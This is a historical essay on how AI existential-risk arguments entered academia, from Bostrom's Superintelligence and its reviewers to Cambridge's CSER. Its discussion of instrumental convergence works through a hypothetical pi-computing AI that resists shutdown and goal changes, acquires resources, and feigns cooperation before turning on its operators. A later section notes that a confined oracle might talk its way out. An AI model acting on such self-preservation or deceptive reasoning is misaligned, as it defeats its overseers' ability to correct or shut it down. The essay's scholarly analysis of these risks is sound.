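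Bostrom's first thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He called it the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and final goals as independent, like the perpendicular axes of a graph. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to something else.

Bostrom's argument depends on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. People tend to expect a clever mind to have human concerns as well, because every clever mind they have met was human. Those concerns came from evolution, which does not produce software. A planner that is good at finding ways to cure a disease could use the same skill to find ways of counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may not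 have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

The most serious objection goes back to Kant, and Chalmers had discussed a version of it in 2010. If there are moral truths, an intelligent enough agent would discover them, and perhaps nobody can fully understand that something is wrong without being moved to avoid it. If so, a superintelligence would be good because it was intelligent. Yudkowsky had assumed something similar when he founded his institute to hasten superintelligence.

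Bostrom gives several answers, none of which requires him to deny that moral truths exist. An agent might be motivated by morality but have a stronger desire that overrides it. It might also plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty a mind needs to appreciate moral truths. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational. Bostrom replies that it may be, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his suffering to happen on Tuesdays.

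This answers the objection but makes the thesis fairly modest. Bostrom says only that such agents are possible, and he doesn't estimate how likely engineers are to build one. He adds that a simple goal would probably be easier to build in than human values, but he doesn't defend this guess about engineering at any length. Later critics have asked whether an intelligence defined so narrowly could do everything the rest of the argument requires.

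### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's second thesis is that a wide range of intelligent agents, even those with very different goals, would probably pursue some of the same things, because these are useful for almost any purpose. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He credits Omohundro with the idea but objects to the word "drive", which suggests an urge. Most adults file a tax return because failing to do so would interfere with their other plans, but nobody would call that a drive.

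One of Bostrom's examples, a system whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi, shows how the reasoning works. Suppose it produces one trillion digits a year and its operators plan to switch it off after a year. If it cooperates, it will produce one trillion digits. If it resists and succeeds, it will run for ten years and produce ten trillion. If it fails, the operators will switch it off at once and it will produce none. If its chance of success is *q*, resisting produces 10*q* trillion digits on average, which is more than one trillion whenever *q* is greater than one in ten.

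A system built to calculate the digits of pi would always have a use for more computers, because pi never ends. A second computer centre would double its output. People own the computers and control the switch, and although the system has no feelings about them, it would produce more digits if they could not interfere. The operators might instead try to give it a new goal, such as calculating a different number. It would resist, like the paperclip machine in Bostrom's 2003 paper. However, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) says that a system that had become very poor might let an advertiser pay to alter its goals.

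On the same figures, a system with less than a one in ten chance of success would produce more digits by cooperating, and its operators would see a harmless machine. Bostrom warns that such an agent could cooperate while that served its goal, then turn on people once it expected to do better without them. But the result depends on some large assumptions. The system has to understand that its operators may switch it off, care about digits it will produce years from now, and have some means of resisting.

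A critic can also reply that most goals people give to machines can be completed. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists goals that would limit an AI's growth, such as using as few resources as possible. But in Bostrom's example, even a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to check its work. It can never be completely certain that it has made 32 good ones, and each test makes success very slightly more probable.

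That reply works only if the system has nothing more valuable to do by its own standards and further checking has no downside. A designer could attach a small penalty to every test or every new machine, and the system would soon stop. The thesis is therefore a warning about what happens by default. Omohundro had likewise described his drives as tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Counteracting them is difficult, and in 2024 the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley was still asking decision theorists to help design agents that pursue their goals competently and also let people turn them off.

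Bostrom also argued that the pressure towards perfect rationality is weaker than Omohundro had claimed. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it expects to meet no bookmakers, or refuses to bet, it has little reason to remove every inconsistency. This doesn't undermine the second thesis, because a system doesn't need to be perfectly consistent to work out that it will calculate nothing while it is switched off. Competition does weaken the thesis, because an agent's equally powerful rivals may already have taken the resources it would want. Bostrom wrote that nobody yet fully understood such cases.

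### The Oxford meetings and the other outlets

FHI held its first AI conference, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011. Demis Hassabis spoke for DeepMind, then a new company, and participants received an early manuscript of what became *Superintelligence*. In December 2012 Oxford hosted that year's AGI conference, and FHI followed it with a meeting on the impacts of AGI. In September 2013 it hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell gave the keynote and Dennett took part. FHI's researchers polled participants at some of these events about when human-level AI would arrive.

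Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published a second paper in *Minds and Machines* in 2012, *Thinking Inside the Box*. It examines an "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. Bostrom had said in 2003 that a confined superintelligence might talk its way out, but had offered little to support the claim. The three now went through the possible ways of controlling an oracle and found weaknesses in each. They concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an AI free to act, but still dangerous.

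In the same year, Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. Moor had previously edited the journal *Minds and Machines*. Yudkowsky, Omohundro, and Muehlhauser with his colleague Anna Salamon contributed chapters on the danger. The editors also gave one part of the book to sceptics, including three who argued that belief in the Singularity rests on faith. Many of the chapters were followed by short responses, such as Hanson's reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon. These let readers see objections that a journal's referees would have made in private, but they were written after the editors had accepted the chapters.

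In 2013 Bostrom published his broader case, about existential risk in general, in *Global Policy*, a refereed journal for scholars and policymakers that the political theorist David Held had helped to found. The paper included a chart showing that scholars had written far more about dung beetles than about human extinction. Bostrom argued that if Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, then 10 million billion lives (10¹⁶) are still to come. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (one part in 10⁸) would then save 100 million lives on average, which he pointed out is a hundred times as valuable as saving a million people. A referee could check the arithmetic and question the ethics without considering whether AI was dangerous.

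Müller then edited a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2014 with papers from the 2012 meeting on AGI's impacts. Its nine articles covered the risks of general AI. This was the closest the subject had come to a journal for people who build AI systems, but many of the contributors were familiar names, including Omohundro, Goertzel, Armstrong and Sandberg.

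### What the referees could judge

The list contains seven individual works and three collections. Yudkowsky's two chapters and Omohundro's paper appeared in edited volumes, and the Springer book was itself an edited volume. Bostrom's paper on the two theses was part of a special issue, while the replies to Chalmers and the 2014 collection each filled special issues. The other three, by Chalmers, by Armstrong and colleagues, and by Bostrom in *Global Policy*, were ordinary articles in philosophy or policy journals. None of the ten appeared in a mainstream machine-learning venue such as NeurIPS or ICML. That doesn't necessarily mean anyone rejected them, since those conferences mostly publish new algorithms, experiments and proofs, and this literature contained very little of that kind of work.

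Where these arguments were published determined who checked them. A philosopher is well qualified to referee the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal, because it concerns what is possible. Whether engineers are likely to build such agents, and whether a machine's abilities could leap ahead in a few weeks, are questions about technology. The most cautious paper has the best-documented review, while the boldest claims about technology, in Yudkowsky's chapter and Omohundro's talk, appeared where there is the least evidence of refereeing.

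The same few people also served as both authors and editors. Goertzel commented on Yudkowsky's draft, edited the proceedings that included Omohundro's paper, replied to Chalmers, and contributed to both the Springer book and the 2014 issue. Small fields often work like this at first, since an editor has only a few knowledgeable people to ask. These publications therefore reflect fewer independent judgements than their number suggests.

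Bostrom was more careful in 2012 than in 2003, when he gave his superintelligence a definite top goal and said little about when it might change that goal. In the later paper he defines intelligence, separates it from moral wisdom, and lists circumstances in which an agent would alter its own goals. Some of this may be due to the three referees. Nine more years of discussion, much of it online, could explain it equally well, and one of those circumstances, involving storage costs, had already appeared in Omohundro's talk.

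Review and publication also gave scholars sources they could cite without embarrassment. Near the start of his 2012 paper in a philosophy journal, Bostrom quotes at length Yudkowsky's passage about the pulp-magazine monsters. Subscribers to SL4 could have read the passage in a draft in 2006, but Bostrom was able to cite it from a book published by Oxford University Press.

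## What did publication by Oxford University Press do for Superintelligence?

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014, and it became a bestseller within weeks. Philosophers and computer scientists reviewed it, and the university later submitted it to a national assessment of its research. A leading academic press, and the professors who approve its books, had judged Bostrom's case worth reading, though their approval could not show that his predictions were right. Several of his most famous admirers had discussed the subject with him before the book came out.

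### The chapter that became a book

Bostrom began the book in 2009, and its AI chapter took over because the problem turned out to be, in Sandberg's words, "much deeper and wider than initially expected". Bostrom had a draft to circulate by January 2011, but the book did not appear for another three and a half years. The two theses from his 2012 paper fill only one of its fifteen chapters. Elsewhere he asks how fast a machine could pass from human level to superintelligence, whether the first project to build one could dominate everybody else, how its makers might control it, and what they should want it to do.

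In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) thanks 60 people for extensive discussions. They include Yudkowsky and Hanson from the old mailing lists, the philosophers Chalmers and Dennett, two founders of DeepMind, and Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who doubted that superintelligence was a real prospect. Eleven people gave especially detailed comments, including four of Bostrom's colleagues at FHI and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI. The draft therefore had many critics, but its closest readers were mostly people who already took the danger seriously.

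One result of the extra length was a clearer treatment of the old question of whether a machine's improvements to itself would keep coming. Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the machine does most of the work itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Bostrom thought a rapid rise more likely than a slow one, but the equation doesn't settle the matter, because no such machine existed and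 its recalcitrance was unknown.

### How the Press chooses its books

Oxford University Press sends a proposal, along with any chapters the author has written, to outside experts. The usual minimum for a scholarly monograph is two reviewers, according to the Press's policy statement in OAPEN's *Oxford University Press*. Under its current guidelines, which may differ from those in force when Bostrom submitted his book, editors should avoid reviewers from the author's own faculty and, where possible, recent colleagues. The reviewers normally know who the author is, since they have to judge whether the author can deliver the book. They also assess its quality, its likely readers and what it would add to existing research. The author then responds to their reports. If the editor is satisfied, the proposal goes to the Delegates, senior professors at Oxford and elsewhere who have the final say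 on every academic title.

According to the Women's Classical Caucus's *Publishing Your Book*, advice to classicists from one of the Press's editors, a proposal with one good report and one bad one still has a chance, because the editor can discuss it with the Delegates. Classics has its own Delegate, but superintelligence was not an academic discipline in 2014, so a professor of another subject, presumably philosophy or computing, must have considered Bostrom's book.

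University presses may also judge a book for the general public by different criteria. *The AE’s Choices about Why, When, and How to Conduct Peer Review*, a guide for their editors, explains that reviewers of such books might look at the author's storytelling or contribution to public debate instead of engagement with current scholarship. Occasionally an editor skips the review altogether. *Superintelligence* was partly a scholarly book, with more than 40 pages of endnotes and a 20-page bibliography, and partly a popular one, which opens with a fable about sparrows who want to adopt an owl. Since presses keep their referees' reports confidential, outsiders cannot tell how strictly anyone examined it.

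Bostrom's editor, Keith Mansfield, was interested in the subject. He had trained as a mathematical physicist and specialised in books on computing, technology and science. According to Language Acts and Worldmaking's *Keith Mansfield*, he has also written three science-fiction novels and gone on to work with FHI. Bostrom thanks him for detailed comments and encouragement. Sympathetic editors are normal in publishing, and they are one reason presses ask outsiders for a second opinion.

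Those outsiders could check whether Bostrom had described existing research correctly, whether his conclusions followed from his premises, and whether he had presented guesses as guesses, but not how a superintelligence would behave. Bostrom wrote in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", though he thought the alternatives were worse, especially the view that people could safely ignore the prospect of superintelligence. He also said that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. A Delegate could therefore approve the book even if they expected superintelligence to be centuries away or thought Bostrom had misjudged the danger.

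### From a web page to chapter 13

The idea of "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) illustrates what happened to online writing when it entered the book. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should carry out humanity's CEV. He began with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and a helpful friend would take that into account. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do the same for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they were better informed, thought more clearly, had become more like the people they wished to be, and had developed together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

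Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) was a progress report on his thinking. He warned readers that the text might be out of date by late June, when he planned to have "an unexpected insight", then added that the insight had taken two days. Halfway through, he said the essay was already obsolete. He left the old material in to show that he was still working on the problem, and said he might drop the whole idea in 2005.

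Ten years later, Bostrom gave the proposal about six pages in a chapter on choosing a superintelligence's values. He names Yudkowsky as its source, quotes the definition in full, calls it "rather poetic" and explains it phrase by phrase. Yudkowsky had offered seven arguments for CEV. Bostrom points out that three are versions of a single argument, which is that any explicit list of rules for an AI will have unintended consequences. He discusses the other four separately. One of these is that CEV leaves room for moral progress, whereas a machine given the moral code of its programmers in an earlier century might have preserved slavery for ever.

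Another argument for CEV is that it would give people less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who could both accept it, since each believes that everybody would reach the right view if they thought about it properly. This may be too hopeful, as Bostrom notes that a selfish group could still gain by excluding others from the people whose wishes count.

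Bostrom also connected CEV to ideal observer theories in ethics, which explain "good" and "right" in terms of what a fully informed and impartial judge would approve of. He treated it as an example of what he calls indirect normativity, in which people give a machine a method of finding the right values instead of a list of them. This let him compare CEV with other methods, the simplest of which is to tell the machine to do whatever is morally right and let it find out what that is. If the correct moral theory is that only pleasure matters, the machine might convert everything it could reach into whatever material produces pleasure most efficiently. This would kill everyone, because human brains are not that material. Bostrom admits that he would rather keep the Milky Way for humanity and let the machine convert only the other galaxies.

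The idea changed in subtler ways too. In June 2004, Yudkowsky meant humanity's volition to be the process that made the machine's decisions, including decisions about its own code. He told the SL4 mailing list that it was "not an external thing that an independent FAI tries to satisfy" (FAI stands for Friendly AI). In Bostrom's account it becomes a final goal, which the machine pursues by estimating what humanity would wish. This suited the rest of the book, which is largely about agents with final goals. Bostrom also reports Yudkowsky's rule that the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In the 2004 document, Yudkowsky had already demoted that rule to something the first version of the system might not include, but Bostrom's main text doesn't mention this, so the proposal looks tidier and more settled in the book than it did on the web.

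Readers also began to argue about the book. Olle Häggström (2014), a Swedish mathematician who had reviewed it for a magazine, devoted a blog post to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the method he thought Bostrom seemed most inclined to endorse. He worried that human values might contradict each other too deeply to be made coherent. Most people would reject a life of constant pleasure in a hospital bed because they want something to strive for. But people who strive for something lack it, and a future in which they had it would be better. Repeating this step might lead back to the hospital bed. In a second post, Häggström discussed Bostrom's alternative, a machine that does what is morally right.

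The book brought CEV to people who had never read LessWrong, but it did not improve every argument, since people on the forum had made similar objections to CEV years earlier. Publishing six pages on CEV with a university press also did not make it any easier to build. Bostrom called his outline "the merest schematic" and said its central concepts were far from anything programmers could write in code. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends CEV only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align a system with a complicated goal.

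### Bestseller and endorsements

*Superintelligence* came seventeenth on the *New York Times* monthly list of bestselling science books for August 2014. That is a smaller achievement than the word "bestseller" suggests, but few books of analytic philosophy get that far. On 2 August Elon Musk tweeted that the book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates said in an online question session in January 2015 that he did not understand why some people weren't concerned about superintelligence, and he recommended Bostrom's book at a conference in China that March. Ough quotes Sam Altman, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others later that year, as calling it "the best thing I've seen" on the risk.

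Khatchadourian (2015) reports in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, that the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit received *Superintelligence* as a work of importance. The subject had lacked expert standing, and their praise seemed to supply it. That praise may have been entirely sincere, but it does not show that the Press's name won them over, because Bostrom had thanked both men in the acknowledgements and had once lodged in Parfit's house. He had also thanked Musk, but not Gates, Altman or Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI at Stanford, so those three are better evidence that the book persuaded new readers. The bookseller NHBS's website quotes the *Sunday Telegraph*, which called the book "A damn hard read", and Nilsson, who said "Every intelligent person should read it".

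Khatchadourian thought Bostrom's contribution was to apply the methods of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the edges of academic life, and that the book was not meant to be deeply original. The chapter on CEV fits that description well. Khatchadourian also suggests that the book succeeded partly because AI had recently made striking advances. He lists Stephen Hawking among those who echoed its warning, but Hawking, together with Stuart Russell and two physicists, had already warned about AI in the *Independent* that May, two months before the book appeared.

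Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) credits the book more than any other with moving worries about AI safety "from 'silly' to 'serious'". The article still rejects the book's conclusion, arguing that catastrophe would require a great deal to go wrong without fail. Lecturers could also use the book without accepting its conclusion. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, from a 2017 seminar at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, diagrams the case as separate claims so that students could examine them one at a time.

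### Searle, Davis and Wilks

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, reviewed the book in the *New York Review of Books* in October 2014. He was famous for a thought experiment about a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Searle thought that computers likewise manipulate symbols without understanding them, and that they have no beliefs or desires unless people choose to describe them that way. He accepted that this did not matter for a computer that only had to fly an aeroplane or win at chess. But the fear that a machine will decide to destroy humanity depends on the machine having real motives, and Searle argued that it could not have them without being conscious.

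Bostrom had answered Searle's objection in advance. In an endnote he disagreed with Searle about what machines could have in principle, and added that the point was irrelevant to the book. The machine Bostrom describes does not need malice to be dangerous. A chess program takes its opponent's queen without wanting anything in Searle's sense, and a system that computes the digits of pi could resist being switched off in the same way. Searle's argument would matter if competent long-term planning required consciousness, but he did not show that it does. Still, his review shows that academic publication did not protect Bostrom from flat dismissal by an eminent philosopher.

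Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a more practical criticism of the book in 2015 in *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's main journals. He thought Bostrom had treated intelligence as a single quantity that could grow without limit, and had assumed that a very large amount of it would make a machine almost omnipotent. He also thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of making a machine behave ethically. Davis suggested choosing a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the machine cannot manipulate them, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He argued that a superintelligence could work out what they would have disapproved of by reading their biographies.

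Rob Bensinger of MIRI published a reply in February 2015. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand the instruction but asked why it would care. Bostrom makes the same point in the book. A machine might know that its designers would hate to have electrodes in their brains and still implant them, because its goal is to make people happy, not to win their approval. This is a good answer if engineers have to give a machine its goals before it can understand language. If the machine learns language first, they could try to make Davis's instruction itself the goal. Bostrom allowed for that order of events when he discussed how a machine might learn what "morally right" means. Davis was right that a machine could learn what such instructions mean, as today's language models did early on, but developers still cannot guarantee that a model will follow them.

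Bostrom would reply to the charge of omnipotence that a machine needs only a large enough lead over people, not unlimited power. How large a lead it could gain depends partly on how much faster thinking helps. Bostrom distinguished machines that think faster than people, machines that think better, and large groups of minds working together. He claimed that any one of these could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks, a computer scientist, found this odd. In a 2019 lecture, he said that processors had become far faster, but that AI had improved because of better theories and algorithms and greater computing capacity. This is a fair warning against equating speed with quality, but it is less effective against Bostrom's claim, since a machine that did a century of research in a year would have more time to find better algorithms.

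### A similar case from a trade publisher

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Little, Brown in the United States and a division of Penguin in Britain. They argued that companies now train AI systems without being able to choose the goals those systems end up with, that a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly kill everyone, and that governments should stop anyone from building one. They were much more confident than Bostrom, as their title shows.

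The title page of *Superintelligence* lists Bostrom's posts at Oxford. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Penguin introduces Yudkowsky as a founder of alignment research, then mentions his place on a *Time* list of influential people in AI and several newspapers that have interviewed or discussed him. The book also carries an endorsement from the actor Stephen Fry. By 2025 fame could give an author some of the credibility that an academic post had given Bostrom. The new book also became a *New York Times* bestseller.

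Some reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book were scathing about more than its argument. The novelist Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*, and Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, called it tendentious and rambling in *The Atlantic*. David Shariatmadari was much kinder in *The Guardian*, finding the case clear but its conclusions hard to accept. New Zealand's *The Listener* opened with familiar ways that fictional characters defeat a rogue computer, such as confusing it with a paradox, and explained why Yudkowsky and Soares thought a real one would be far harder to beat. *Der Spiegel* had also drawn a comparison with fiction when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, writing that his "sober and cool" text made film plots seem plausible.

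The comparison to Scientology suggests that some critics still saw Yudkowsky as the leader of a sect, a charge that would have been harder to make against an Oxford professor. But the publisher is only one of several possible reasons for the harsher tone. Bostrom filled his book with qualifications and did not call for the AI industry to be shut down. Reviewers in 2025 were also judging familiar companies and products. And Searle had rejected Bostrom's central premise as firmly as anyone rejected Yudkowsky's. We cannot determine from two books published eleven years apart how much of the difference was due to the publisher.

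The book's effect inside the university is easier to document. Oxford's 2014 submission to the national research assessment relied on Bostrom's work on catastrophic risk in general. A submission to the next round, REF 2021, put *Superintelligence* first among the publications behind FHI's influence on AI policy. The later works it cited include a 2020 report on the "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to share any extraordinarily large profits with the rest of humanity. The report developed an economic idea from Bostrom's book.

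## How did Cambridge come to have a centre for existential risk?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began as an attempt to make an embarrassing subject respectable. The philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, announced it in November 2012, when it had no premises and no long-term funding. It took them more than two years to hire researchers. Their worry about AI came before the centre, whereas at Oxford a benefactor had paid for a general institute that turned to AI years later.

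### A taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011 Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn and asked what he was working on. Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to make AI less dangerous and thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Price (2013) recalls that he knew Good's argument but had never met anybody who found it so pressing, least of all someone with a career in software.

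Price was about to take up a chair in philosophy at Cambridge. He already knew Rees, who was master of Trinity College and had been president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science. Rees had been writing about catastrophic risk for years, though mostly about biotechnology. Price thought he could be a "catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles, so he took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity. Colleagues there queued to thank Tallinn for his work on Skype, which kept them in touch with distant grandchildren.

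Price's view was milder than Tallinn's, and he claimed no great expertise. He argued that human intelligence accounts for our success as a species but evolved under tight limits, such as a skull that has to fit through the birth canal, and that technology will probably get round those limits. He saw no compelling reason to expect people to come through such a change in reasonable shape. He asked anyone who doubted that machines could get so far to name the stage of evolution, from fish to early mammals to humans, that machines could never match. This is a fair challenge to somebody who thinks human-level AI is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect such AI soon or to think its arrival will go badly.

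### Borrowing a reputation

*Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) gives the fullest account of what the founders wanted. In spring 2012 Price remarked to Rees that people regarded some of the issues they had in mind as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be going without attention only because people saw them that way. From then on they planned to use "the reputation that we ourselves had at hand", both Cambridge's and their distinguished supporters', to make neglected subjects more respectable.

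Price wrote this ten years later, but he was just as open at the time. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), an Associated Press report, quotes him as hoping to push the concern forward "in the respectable scientific community". In the University of Cambridge's announcement, he asks what better place there could be to give these issues the "academic respectability that they deserve".

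CSER also planned to help work out which of the neglected risks needed attention and which ones scientists could safely ignore. This second job is in tension with the first, because a centre that has lent its name to a risk has something to lose by finding that the risk is negligible.

Whitehead reports in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* that 26 scientists had signed on to support CSER around the time of its first public lecture. They included the cosmologist Stephen Hawking, the economist Partha Dasgupta, the zoologist Robert May and the geneticist George Church. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and David Chalmers, who had brought the singularity into philosophy journals, also joined the advisory board. The founders needed names like these, and Whitehead took the calibre of the advisers as a sign of how seriously people were treating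 the issue. That is reasonable for catastrophic risk in general, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because most of these advisers were experts in something else and lending a name takes very little time.

### Robots in the headlines

Journalists covering the centre mostly referred to films. The Associated Press mentioned HAL. The *BBC* (2012) reported that researchers would study the risk of a "robot uprising wiping out human race", and explained that Skynet was the rogue computer system in the *Terminator* films. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots taking* (2012) included the phrase "believe it or not". SiliconANGLE also referred to the *Terminator* films in its title, *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess “Terminator” Threat* (2012). Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for ‘terminator studies’* (2012)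 repeated a story from the *Daily Mail*. One of the few sober reports was Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012) in *New Scientist*, which listed runaway robots alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change.

The university had invited some of this with its announcement, which opened with Good, mentioned that he had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and gave far more space to AI than to any other danger. The announcement also quoted Price on a possible "Pandora's box" moment and repeated Tallinn's remark about cancer. Both appeared in one headline about "Cambridge boffins". *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, collected that headline and several others.

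According to the Practical Ethics post, the mockery arose because people judge from the surface of a message whether it deserves any thought, and drop it if it looks silly. The post adds that they never ask what the experts think, although in this case they would have found that the experts disagreed. Price had made a related point in the university's announcement. He said that if the risks were real, it would be an additional danger for "sociological reasons" to keep them out of serious research.

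### The reputation trap

Price later developed this remark into a general account of why respectable academics avoid certain subjects. His main example is cold fusion. In 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced evidence of nuclear fusion at around room temperature in palladium loaded with a heavy form of hydrogen. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed, and the field became a well-known example of bad science.

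Price focuses mainly on what happened afterwards. A few researchers went on reporting positive results, but hardly anyone outside the field would examine them, because they regarded cold fusion as pseudoscience after the early attempts to repeat it had failed. That reasoning is circular, and it persists because any scientist who looks at the new results with an open mind risks becoming an outcast too. Price calls this a reputation trap. Even good evidence cannot get researchers out of it, because nobody with a reputation to lose will listen to them.

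He accepts that such traps are often useful, because they keep a science stable enough for ordinary research and far more fringe ideas have failed than have turned out to be right. They do harm when wrongly dismissing an idea would be disastrous and investigating it would take little effort. Price follows the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that people already adjust for how bad a mistake would be. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out to be healthy, so as not to send home one who is having a heart attack. A criminal court lets some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. Price thinks scientists should be as cautious as the emergency room and take warnings of catastrophe seriously, even though many may turn out to be false alarms.

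In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) turned the idea into a slogan and used it to criticise the journal *Nature*, whose editors had dismissed talk of AI doom as fearmongering. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a rough ceiling on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everybody.

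This principle makes it hard to justify ignoring AI risk altogether, but it gives little further guidance. Almost any imagined disaster qualifies if the imagined damage is large enough, so a centre still needs another way to choose what to study. A false alarm also costs little only when taking the risk seriously means paying some researchers. If it means halting an industry, as MIRI now wants, a mistake in either direction could do great harm.

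Cold fusion is also an awkward example for Price, because he bet on it and lost. In mid-2019 the three physicists judging the bet decided that neither of the two inventors he had followed most closely had shown that his device was more likely than not to work. By then Google had spent $10 million on the question without finding the effect that Fleischmann and Pons reported. Price takes comfort that the judges were more willing than some of his opponents to agree that the subject deserved a serious look. Some of the critics who wouldn't agree even to that had links to the Silicon Valley rationalists, the community around LessWrong, whose own fears about AI many academics were dismissing just as quickly. Price has continued to argue for taking cold fusion seriously, most recently in *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price 2025).

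CSER's launch only partly fits Price's theory. He was right to expect ridicule, but the theory also predicts that respectable people who approach a tainted subject will lose their standing, and there is little sign that the founders or their advisers did. Price kept his chair and in 2016 became academic director of a second, much richer centre. Perhaps the risk to their reputations was never very great, since Rees had published a book on the end of civilisation in 2003 and Oxford had housed FHI for seven years by 2012. Or perhaps Rees's standing protected the centre as planned, because a former president of the Royal Society is hard to dismiss as a crank.

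A junior researcher who depends on the next hiring panel has no such protection, and the launch reveals very little about people in that position. A workshop that CSER held at Trinity in 2017, five years after the launch, gives a hint. The organisers invited some speakers they called "mavericks", who felt that their reputations had suffered because they studied nanotechnology risk, geoengineering, cold fusion or AI risk. AI risk could still be grouped with those other subjects. By 2023 Price was citing Stuart Russell, who had given the BBC's Reith Lectures, as proof that the worried scientists "are not fringe figures".

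### The wait for money and staff

After the announcement, Price approached FHI about raising money together. In January 2013 they applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", to be led by Price, Rees, Dasgupta and Bostrom. The bid got through the first two rounds. Meanwhile, Tallinn gave a seed donation that paid for lectures, workshops and grant writing, and Cambridge's research centre for the humanities and social sciences agreed to host CSER.

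Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, ran CSER day to day and became its founding executive director. Tallinn's money bought out part of his time from Oxford, and for a while he worked for both institutes. Sandberg calls him "instrumental" in establishing CSER. Cambridge's decision to house the subject was therefore not fully independent of Oxford's, since CSER relied on FHI's administrator and shared its first big grant application with FHI's director.

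The European bid, which would have had CSER hiring a research team in spring 2014, presumably failed, because the first appointments came a year later. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a submission to the 2021 national research assessment, dates Ó hÉigeartaigh's Cambridge post from April 2015. Shahar Avin, a researcher who later worked on AI, started that September, and at least four more people had joined by January 2017.

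CSER's first large research grant came in 2015 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, for a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk. One of the project's five parts was about reputation, including the prejudice that CSER's founders had set out to overcome. CSER argued in its application that science "is not good at casting its net widely", and that the usual slow sorting of good ideas from bad could take too long when the danger is extreme.

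### Plagues, climate and the Pope

CSER always presented itself as a centre for extreme risks in general, not just AI. Price had noticed early on that the scholars he met agreed that catastrophic risk was important but disagreed about where it would come from. One Cambridge zoologist was most afraid of designer bacteria and thought the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched. A broad scope meant the centre could recruit people like him, to whom an institute devoted to AI would have had little to offer.

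The way CSER defined its subject helped the centre. Bostrom had counted the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, which invites questions about what that potential is. Ó hÉigeartaigh used a similar definition in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, but CSER's formal documents are plainer. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues describe the centre's subject as "human extinction or civilisational collapse" in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, their evidence to a parliamentary inquiry. An epidemiologist or a climate scientist can work on the collapse of civilisation without having any opinion about the far future.

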